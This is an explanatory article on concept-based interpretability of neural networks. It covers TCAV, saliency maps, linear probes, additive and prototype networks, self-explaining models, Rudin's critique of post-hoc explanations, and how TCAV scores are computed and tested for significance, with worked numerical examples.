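# Interpretable-by-design architectures and Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)

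## What it means to link a network's decision to a human concept

Concept-based explanation, a branch of machine-learning research, describes what a neural network computes in terms of properties people can name, such as "striped" in a photograph or "irregular border" in a picture of a mole. Engineers can build a network so that its decision passes through such properties, or they can measure how a finished network's decisions depend on them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, to measure this dependence in networks that are already trained. TCAV shares only the use of human concepts with the purpose-built architectures, although it is often listed beside them.

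In this literature, a concept is usually a property or idea that people can recognise and name, and that someone gives to a method through examples, labels or a description. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also includes clusters of similar images that a network forms by itself and typical training examples ("prototypes"), because both are easier to grasp than single pixels.

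The standard example comes from Kim and colleagues. A network labels a photo "zebra", and somebody wants to know whether the stripes contributed to that label. They may not have, because a zebra also has four legs and a mane and usually stands in dry grass. A network that had learned to respond to the grass would label many zebra photos correctly.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores the photo as an array of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a colour image as a grid with a height, a width and three colour channels; in the common 8-bit format, each entry is a number from 0 to 255. ResNet-50, an image classifier, takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers across the three channels.

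A neural network sends these numbers through a series of layers. In outline, each layer multiplies and adds the previous layer's numbers using weights fixed during training, then applies a simple non-linear rule (often replacing every negative number with zero). The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation for a given photo. Near the end of ResNet-50, the activation is a block of 7 by 7 by 2,048 numbers. Kim and colleagues flatten such a block into a single list, here with 100,352 entries, and treat the entries as the coordinates of a point, so every photo has a position in the layer's activation space.

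The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called the logit. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations usually work with the logit, because a probability also depends on the other classes. Suppose the zebra logit is 5, the horse logit is 4 and there are no other classes. The probability of "zebra" is then 73 per cent. If the horse logit drops to 1, the probability rises to 98 per cent, even though the zebra logit is still 5. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, encountered this problem when they generated artificial images to show what a network associates with a class. An image can have a high probability for a class because the other scores are low, so they maximised the logit instead and got clearer pictures.

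Another tool needed is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the zebra logit with respect to each input number. Each derivative is the change in the logit per unit of input when that number changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The pass can also stop at a middle layer, which gives the derivatives with respect to that layer's activation. A gradient describes only small changes around one photo, so it is no guide to the effect of a large change, such as painting the zebra brown.

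### What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

A feature attribution gives every input feature a number for its importance to an output. When the features are pixels, the numbers make a picture of their own, a saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues derived theirs by starting from a model simple enough to read directly, in which the class score of an image I is

S(I) = w·I + b

where I is the list of pixel values, w a list of weights and b a constant. In such a model the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular photo a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For each pixel Simonyan and colleagues took the largest slope among the three colour channels, ignoring its sign, and drew that as brightness. A bright pixel is therefore one where a small change would move the logit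 a lot, in either direction.

Such maps can locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in the object-localisation task of a 2013 image-recognition contest, although their network had trained only on image labels, not object positions. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on positions.

On the zebra photo, the bright pixels would probably cover the animal's flank, which counts against the theory that the network relies on grass. They wouldn't show whether stripes mattered, because the flank also contains the black-and-white contrast, the short coat and the barrel shape of the body. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) calls this a fundamental problem with attribution methods, which highlight where in the input the model responds to something but do not explain what it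 responds to.

Kim and colleagues add two criticisms of saliency maps. Each map explains only one picture, so anyone who wants to make a claim about zebras in general has to look through the maps one by one and form an impression. The user also can't choose which property the map picks up. In their hypothetical example, the ears are brighter in one cat photo's map than in another's, but the two maps don't show how important ears were for the label "cat".

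*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the gap between important pixels and meaningful concepts, and tries to close it with maps that show where each concept appears. Concept methods have the opposite problem. TCAV produces a score for a whole class, and *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this score doesn't show where the concept is in an image or how much it contributed to a particular prediction. For someone with a single puzzling photo, a saliency map may be more useful than a TCAV score.

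### A concept as a direction in activation space

To ask whether stripes affect a network's decision, an analyst first needs something inside the network that represents stripes. Kim and colleagues get it from examples. The analyst collects photos of striped things and a second set of random photos, runs both sets through the network, and records each photo's activations at one layer as a point, which gives two sets of points.

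A linear classifier is about the simplest rule that can separate the clouds. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and labels a point "striped" if the total is above zero. The points where the total is zero form the boundary, which is a line in a space with two coordinates and a plane in a space with three. With 100,352 coordinates, it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space.

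Suppose a layer's activations have only two coordinates, and training gives the classifier weights of 3 and 4 and a constant of −10. A photo with activation (4, 2) scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, which puts it on the striped side of the boundary, while a photo at (1, 1) scores −3 and falls on the other side. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to the boundary and points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Scaled to length one, it becomes (0.6, 0.8), the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes at that layer. TCAV combines the CAV with the gradient of the zebra logit to measure the share of zebra photos for which a small step in the CAV's direction would raise that logit.

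Kim and colleagues base the idea that a flat boundary can separate activations inside a deep network partly on Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer they studied, without letting the probes alter the network. In ResNet-50, probes that predicted the photo's class had an error of 99 per cent on the raw pixels and 31 per cent at the last block of layers, and the error fell at nearly every step between. A layer can't add information about the photo that the previous layer lacked, but deeper layers make the information easier for a linear rule to use. As an illustration, Alain and Bengio note that a photo of a lion would save the viewer's life, while a page of raw computer code that holds more information would not.

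A probe can also predict something other than the network's own classes. It then tests whether the layer contains information about that factor, so a positive result shows fairly little. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, and the probes' error dropped from 8 to 2 per cent across its layers even though the weights were random. So if a hyperplane cleanly separates striped photos from the others, stripes can be read from the activations, but the zebra logit may not depend on them, which is why TCAV also needs the gradient.

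Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from a network's space to a human one. The axes of the network's space are the quantities it works with, pixels and activations, and the axes of the human space are concepts. A CAV is an attempt at a linear version of this function. They accept that the function may fail to explain some of what the network does and will never cover every concept people have.

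### Explaining a network afterwards or building the explanation in

A post-hoc method explains a network after training, without changing it. A network is interpretable by design if its structure or training makes specified parts of its computation readable. In most of machine learning the distinction is easy to make, since a small decision tree is readable as it stands and a deep network is not. Poeta and colleagues note that it is harder to make for concept methods, because the by-design models are deep networks too. They count a network as interpretable by design if it has an explicit layer of concepts that influences its predictions.

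By that criterion TCAV is post hoc. It requires no retraining or modification of the network, and the photos of striped things can come from outside the training data. The analysis tells a classifier's owner one more fact about it but leaves the classifier as opaque as before. Kim and colleagues contrast TCAV with inherently interpretable models, which they consider burdensome for people who already have a network that performs well. *Detecting Concepts*, Li's textbook chapter on TCAV, reserves "intrinsically interpretable" for designs such as the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone.

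### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. People would find "It is a zebra because it has stripes" convincing even if the network had learned to respond to dry grass instead, in which case the explanation would be unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. People also cannot check faithfulness by judging whether an explanation seems sensible, because if they understood the model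 well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make good decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers.

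*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* cites a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues in which some attribution methods produced similar saliency maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Since a network with random weights has learned nothing, those maps cannot be very informative about what the trained network learned.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a network described as interpretable by design, or "inherently interpretable", must pass the same tests as a post-hoc explanation before anyone relies on that claim. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. A determined critic will find inputs where the explanation doesn't match the model. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs.

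### Where the methods came from

Building concepts into a model is the older of the two ideas. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used a layer of attributes such as shape and colour to recognise animals from a description alone, without training photos of them. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and matched these to a table of 85 attributes. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, predicted an object's attributes and then used the predictions to name it.

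Farhadi and colleagues also found a problem that persists in the field. A "wheel" classifier trained on cars, buses and motorbikes may learn "metallic" instead, because metal surrounds every wheel in the training images. In their training set, the labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71. In a second set, which included wooden carriages, the labels had a correlation of only 0.17, but the classifiers' predictions still had a correlation of 0.56. Choosing features that could distinguish cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and likewise within each other class, reduced the correlation between predictions to 0.28.

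Neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon overtook the attribute models in accuracy, according to Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Linear probes arrived in 2016. Kim and colleagues posted TCAV in 2017 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. In 2020 Koh and colleagues, including Kim, revived the attribute design inside modern networks and named it the concept bottleneck model. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, trace the same line of work back to 2009 and describe a problem similar to the wheel problem. Many recent bottleneck models take their concept scores from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and CLIP's score for a cat's tail goes up even on photos that show only the cat's face.

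## Choosing between a transparent design and an explanation added afterwards

A transparent (interpretable-by-design) architecture is an option only for someone who can still train the network. As Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, a network with this design produces its explanation in the same pass as its prediction, without a separate explainer.

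Transparent designs differ in what they expose. Additive models expose each input feature's contribution, and prototype networks expose the training examples that an image resembles. Self-explaining networks expose a small set of concepts with a weight for each, which the network recomputes for every input. An attention layer exposes attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input counts when the network averages the parts. A concept layer, as in the concept bottleneck model, exposes the values of the named concepts from which the network computes its answer.

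### Additive models

An additive model gives every input feature its own curve and adds up the heights. For a yes-or-no prediction, the logit is

logit = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where x₁ to x_K are the features (a patient's age or blood pressure, say), β is a constant, and each f is a curve, or "shape function", that depends on one feature only. If all the curves are straight lines, this is ordinary logistic regression. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, used a small neural network for each curve and trained all of them together.

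Because each small network receives a single number, a plot of its output against its input shows everything it does. A reader could compute a prediction by hand by reading one height per feature off the plots and adding them up. This is why Agarwal and colleagues call the plots an exact description of the model and not just an explanation. They also shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A positive height then means that the feature's value raises the probability above the baseline for the class.

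Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through one prediction for a passenger on the Titanic, using a related model whose three terms each depend on two features. The constant (−0.010) and the three terms (0.005, −2.012 and 0.097) add up to a logit of about −1.92, or a survival probability of 13 per cent. The −2.012 term accounts for nearly the whole total, so a reader knows which term's plot to look at.

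In a purely additive model, no feature can change the effect of another. Rain might put off weekend cyclists more than commuters, for example, and a model with one curve for rain and one for the day of the week can't represent that. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add terms that each depend on two features and that readers can inspect as heat maps. On a dataset of bicycle hire, Koike measured an error of about 100 for an additive model without these terms and 49 with them.

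The loss of accuracy is often much smaller. Agarwal and colleagues' additive networks scored 0.830 at predicting deaths in intensive care, and unrestricted networks scored 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For Californian house prices, the additive networks had an error of 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the unrestricted networks. Koike reduced this error to 0.462 with an additive model that included pairs of features. The two results come from separate experiments, but their linear baselines had the same error on this dataset (0.728), so the comparison is probably fair.

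An exact description can still be hard to read. Agarwal and colleagues designed their networks to learn sharp jumps because real data contain them. For example, their house-price curve jumps at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. Koike objects that unrestricted shape functions, especially two-feature surfaces, become so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's model allows only smooth shapes with a single peak or low point. On the bicycle data its error was 66, lower than that of the purely additive models but higher than that of the models with unrestricted feature pairs.

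Agarwal and colleagues also note that additive models are interpretable only if their input features are. An additive model of the zebra photo would have 150,528 curves, one for each pixel value, and none of them would show how stripes affect the prediction.

### Prototype networks

For photographs, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of an image with parts of training images. They tested it on photos of 200 bird species. Ordinary convolutional layers first turn the photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of up to 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to every cell and converts it into a similarity score:

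similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results to get the logit for each species. It has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total.

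Training has three stages. In the first, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species, while the rest of the network learns. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, one penalty pulls at least one cell of each training photo towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes all its cells away from the prototypes of other species. In the second stage, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photo of the same species, so that they can show it as a real piece of a photo. In the third, they adjust only the last layer's weights, driving the negative ones towards zero so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is a woodpecker because it is not a sparrow".

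In a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototype of a woodpecker's head, and its wing scored 4.392 for similarity to a prototype wing. Both scores go directly into the logit. Adding a prototype layer to the same networks changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points, depending on the convolutional layers. Training needed only species labels, with no annotation of heads or wings.

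*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes correspond to meaningful parts of the data. The third reason is the weakest, because ProtoPNet measures similarity as the distance between lists of numbers produced by an ordinary deep network. A viewer who sees two woodpecker heads side by side still has to guess whether the colour, the beak or the texture made them similar. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, distinguishes using prototypes in a prediction from making their meaning explicit, and describes networks that use prototypes without explaining what they mean.

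### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model, in which each feature has a fixed weight. They replace the features with a few concept values h₁(x) to h_k(x), which one part of the network computes from the input x, and let another part compute a fresh weight θ for each concept and each input:

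f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values and their weights.

On its own, this formula guarantees very little. If h₁ were always 1, the weight θ₁(x) could contain an entire opaque network, and the explanation would just repeat the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty that grows with the difference between the actual gradient of f and the gradient f would have if the weights were constants. When the penalty is close to zero, the weights barely change for similar inputs, and each weight is roughly the rate at which the output changes with small changes in its concept value. The engineer chooses a setting that balances this stability against accuracy.

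Experts can supply the concepts, or the network can learn them. A network that learns its own concepts must be able to reconstruct the input from a few concept values, and people interpret each concept by looking at the training examples that score highest on it. In a network for handwritten digits, the examples that scored highest on one concept had diagonal strokes, and that concept counted in favour of 7. A person had to choose the description "diagonal strokes", so part of the explanation still came after training.

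*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constraints in the training objective, which only encourage a property, from constraints in the architecture, which guarantee it for every input. Training encourages a self-explaining network to be stable, but this stability may fail on inputs unlike the training data. An additive model's output is always a sum of separate terms because the architecture computes it that way.

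### A gradient and a contribution, with numbers

Suppose a network computes a stripe value s and a horse-shape value h, each between 0 and 1, and its zebra logit is min(1, s + h), the smaller of 1 and the sum. Either cue can then be enough on its own. For a photo with s = h = 0.8, the sum is 1.6, so the logit is 1. A tiny change in s leaves the sum above 1 and the logit unchanged, so the gradient for s is zero. TCAV relies on this gradient, so it would not count the photo among those where stripes raise the logit. Yet removing the stripes (s = 0) lowers the logit from 1 to 0.8.

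*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradient predicts the effect of removing a feature only if the network is nearly linear over that change.

Removing features one at a time doesn't determine how much the stripes contributed either. Removing the stripes or the horse shape alone lowers the output by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the separate drops add up to less than half of the joint drop. The stripes' contribution has no single value because it depends on whether the horse shape is present.

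For the same photo, the additive logit 0.6s + 0.5h is 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88. The contribution of s is exactly 0.48, and removing the stripes lowers the logit by that amount, whatever the value of h. But an additive logit cannot represent the rule "either cue is enough", because if stripes alone add 1 and the horse shape alone adds 1, the two together must add 2.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

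*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time misrepresents it in one case in ten, so a user can't rely on it for any particular case.

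An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model described a trend in the scores rather than how COMPAS computes them.

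Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, performance differed by at most 1 per cent between algorithms on a fixed dataset, and Rudin's team gained more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning black boxes when an equally accurate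 interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The argument against explanations that imitate a network is strong, but it doesn't apply to TCAV, which takes derivatives of the network itself. A statement such as "the zebra logit rises along this vector for 80 per cent of zebra photos" can be exactly true without replacing the network with another model. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out detail does apply to TCAV, since a true statement about one vector omits most of the computation.

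### The cost of starting again

Kim and colleagues reply that starting again may take substantial resources for people who already have an accurate network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who favour transparent designs, accept that an explanation added afterwards may be the only option for an existing network. Rudin grants that interpretable models take more computation and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them. She considers this a smaller burden than a flawed decision about somebody's liberty or health. Rudin also mentions an X-ray classifier that was using the word "portable" in the image, and accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the fault. Rebuilding the network may therefore be unnecessary for finding errors of this kind.

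Some replies dispute the premise about accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review, argues that transparent algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. The numbers above support this only in part. Plain additive models sometimes lose a lot of accuracy, but pairwise terms recover much of it, and ProtoPNet lost a few points with some convolutional layers and gained with others. Barbiero and colleagues, who built interpretable language models that match opaque equivalents, go further than Rudin and call the trade-off between accuracy and transparency an artefact of design. The accuracy objection looks weaker for a new project than it did in 2018, but the cost objection still applies to anyone with a finished network.

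*No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and that even the usual examples, such as decision trees, need explaining. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) adds that researchers have to measure whether people can understand a model, since they cannot infer it from the model's design.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

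Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs proposed a definition with five conditions in August 2026. Guide Labs builds language models of this kind, including Steerling-8B, so it has an interest in a definition that its own designs can meet. Most of the conditions are useful for judging other designs too.

Nativeness requires that the quantities in an explanation be part of the computation that produces the output. Agreement requires that the explanation predict in advance, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the logit. In the additive example, the explanation predicts that removing stripes will lower the logit by 0.48, which matches the observed drop. When the logit is min(1, s + h), the gradient predicts no change but the logit drops by 0.2, so the gradient fails the agreement requirement for any tolerance below 0.2.

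Changing an input may not be a valid test if the result is unlike the network's training data. If an analyst covers a zebra's stripes with a grey patch, and the training images contained no such patches, the network's output may reflect the unfamiliar patch more than the missing stripes. Guide Labs deals with this by hiding random words during training, so that the model is trained on inputs with missing words.

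The other two conditions, interpretation and coverage, are about meaning. Interpretation requires the human description of a quantity to match what the quantity encodes. A value labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender (an instance of leakage) fails this condition, even if its numerical effect on the output is correct. Coverage requires the quantities to account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation to report the remainder.

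Each condition depends on a particular design choice. Only concept labels in the training data tie the network's quantities to human descriptions. Computing each concept's contribution requires a concept layer on the path to the output. Without the extra training penalties, the unnamed remainder can determine most of the prediction, in which case the list of contributions is correct but accounts for little of the prediction.

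Additive models satisfy nativeness, agreement and coverage through their structure. Whether they satisfy interpretation depends on the features, and validity can fail if someone changes only one of two features that always change together. ProtoPNet may not satisfy interpretation. A self-explaining network agrees with interventions only approximately, because its weights change with the input. TCAV doesn't satisfy nativeness, because its vector comes from a separate classifier and the network may not use it.

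Whether a model meets the definition depends on the chosen kind of explanation, set of interventions, tolerance and coverage threshold. With a loose enough tolerance, many models would pass. Madsen and colleagues themselves say that meeting the conditions doesn't make every neuron understandable.

### Equally accurate networks, contradictory explanations

Even a faithful explanation describes only the network produced by one training run. Madsen and colleagues call this problem explanatory multiplicity. They cite 2022 work by Brunet and others in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same feature. A bank might tell an applicant that a long credit history counted against the loan, when an equally accurate model would have counted it in the applicant's favour. Advice based on one model, such as reducing debt by a certain amount, may also fail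 under another.

*The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2025) supports transparent designs by pointing to systematic disagreement between post-hoc methods applied to the same prediction of the same model. A design with one built-in explanation removes that disagreement, but a second training run can still produce a different explanation, which is a separate problem.

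Guide Labs fixes the list of concepts, the way of computing contributions and the meaning of "absent" before training, so that the explanations from every run use the same terms. The weights still differ between runs, however, and the contributions may too. Additive models have a similar difficulty. Suppose features a and b always have the same value. Then 0.8a − 0.2b and 0.1a + 0.5b give identical predictions, both equal to 0.6a, but b lowers the output in one formula and raises it in the other. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) discusses this problem under the name concurvity. In its benchmark, four ways of fitting an additive model produced very similar curves, so the ambiguity isn't always large in practice. Training a model several times and comparing the explanations is a simple way to check how much they vary.

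### Matching the situation to a route

The choice depends mostly on what the analyst can change and what the explanation is for.

| Situation | Route | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to training | A post-hoc method such as TCAV | TCAV needs the network's activations and gradients; with outputs alone, an analyst can only vary the input |
| No concept labels | A prototype or self-explaining network if training is possible; otherwise TCAV with a small set of example images | People have to work out what a prototype or learned concept means |
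| Need to correct concepts | A concept bottleneck model, where a person can change a concept's value and recompute the answer | Training needs a source of concept labels, and the values must mean what their names say |
| Need to know what is left unexplained | A concept layer that reports the unnamed remainder, or an additive model if the input features are meaningful | A small remainder doesn't prove that the named parts have the right names |

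## Running TCAV on a finished network

To run TCAV, an analyst needs a trained network with accessible activations and gradients, photos of the class under study, examples of the concept, and a pool of random examples. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the PyTorch explanation library Captum, pairs one set of striped images with two different random sets and trains a linear classifier on each pair. Each classifier gives one concept activation vector, which gives one score per class.

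### Choosing examples and layers

Concept photos can come from a labelled dataset or an image search. Thirty per concept were enough for Kim and colleagues to find that "arms" mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" label than the other concepts they tried. A larger set is safer. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of photos for three image classifiers. They found that the CAVs' accuracy on new photos stayed high with more than 60, and they recommend at least 60 per concept. Even a standard collection can fall short of this. Broden, a widely used set of labelled textures, objects and colours, averages about 50 examples per concept, according to Wenkmann and Garreau's *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2026).

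Random examples are much easier to get, because the analyst can draw them from the network's training data or any large unlabelled collection. The choice of collection does affect what the vector means.

The analyst also has to pick one or more layers, and each layer gives the concept a different vector. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise colours from almost any layer, while objects and people became easier to recognise in later layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses mostly layers near the output and concentrates on CAVs that classify at least 90 per cent of held-out photos correctly. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) avoids hand-picking layers by testing five evenly spaced ones.

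### Fitting the vector

The analyst trains the linear classifier on the activations of the concept photos and one random set, then scales its weights to length one to get the CAV. Before using the CAV, the analyst should test the classifier on photos it has not seen. Kim and colleagues held out a test set a third the size of the training set. If the two groups are the same size, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a vector from a classifier near that level should not be called "striped".

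### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

Let *a* be the activation of an input *x* at the chosen layer, h(a) the class logit that the rest of the network computes from it, and v the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept, for this input, is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The middle expression defines the quantity as the change in the logit when the activation moves a tiny distance ε along the CAV, divided by ε. Software computes it using the right-hand expression, multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adding the products. One backward pass per photo is enough, because the same gradient can be used for every concept at that layer.

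The TCAV score for the class is the share of its inputs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of inputs of the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs of the class)

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the analyst has five zebra photos, each with its own gradient. The table gives the sensitivities for the CAV from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), and for a second CAV, (0.4, 0.917), about 13 degrees away.

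| Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.4, 0.917) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| (2, −1) | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| (−1, 0.3) | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| **TCAV score** | **3/5** | **2/5** |

Stripes raise the logit for most of the photos with the first CAV but lower it for most with the second. Only the fourth photo's sensitivity changes sign, but with five photos that moves the TCAV score from 0.6 to 0.4. The average sensitivity changes much less, from 0.27 to 0.21, and stays positive.

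The score ignores the size of each sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 1, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that stripes account for 60 per cent of the prediction. Kim and colleagues chose a count because it is easy to interpret for a whole class, and note that another measure could take size into account.

Some layers are unsuitable for the count. In ResNet-50, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last block of 7 by 7 by 2,048 activations. The zebra logit is therefore a weighted sum of these activations, and its gradient is the same list of weights for every photo. Every photo then has the same sensitivity to a given CAV, so that CAV can only score 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out every layer with no non-linear step after it.

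Implementations also differ in the gradient they use. Captum's tutorial uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the photo. This can give a different score from the formula above, so anyone comparing published scores should check which gradient produced them.

### Comparing two concepts directly

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. Photos of brown hair and photos of black hair, for instance, differ from random photos in much the same ways, so the two concepts may have nearly equal scores for a class. Kim and colleagues handle such cases with relative TCAV, which replaces the random photos with examples of a second concept. A classifier trained to separate brown hair from black hair yields a vector that points from black towards brown and leaves out much of what the two have in common. The sensitivity formula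 and the count stay the same.

To compare three or more concepts, the analyst uses examples of one concept as the positive set and combines examples of all the others into the negative set. Kim and colleagues built their relative vector for stripes this way, with dotted and meshed textures as the negative examples. They used relative vectors for many of their results, including those for zebras.

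A high relative score for stripes supports the claim that stripes favour "zebra" more than dots do, but not the claim that stripes favour "zebra" at all. Suppose that moving from random photos towards stripes changes the zebra logit at a rate of −0.1, and moving towards dots changes it at a rate of −0.5. Moving from dots towards stripes then raises the logit at a rate of 0.4 before scaling, even though stripes themselves lower it. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the vector, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

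### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of photos produce a CAV, even two random sets, and that CAV will have a score for every class. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the analysis, typically 500 times, with the same concept photos and a new random set each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test to see whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

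A Bonferroni correction makes the criterion stricter by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score failed the significance test and was excluded.

With 500 runs, however, the test also detects very small differences. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, t is about 3.4, so the difference from 0.5 is significant at the usual thresholds, even though the concept raises the logit for only 53% of the photos on average.

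Nicolson and colleagues measure the chance score instead of assuming it is 0.5. They train random CAVs on pairs of random sets and score them in the same way as concept CAVs. Then they compare the average score of 30 concept CAVs with the average of the random ones, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and a significance threshold of 0.01. The random average is often very close to 0.5, as we would expect, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. Measuring the chance score matters when a particular sample of random CAVs averages, say, 0.6. A concept that also scores 0.6 would then pass a test against 0.5 but fail the comparison with random CAVs.

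Both tests compare averages, so a meaningless concept can pass them. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random photos. Their average activation differs by chance from that of other random photos, and because every run uses the same 50, all the CAVs share this difference. Their scores might then average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the scores of random CAVs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 30 scores in each group, Welch's test gives a t of about 5.4. The concept passes easily, although scores as extreme as 0.9 are common among the random CAVs.

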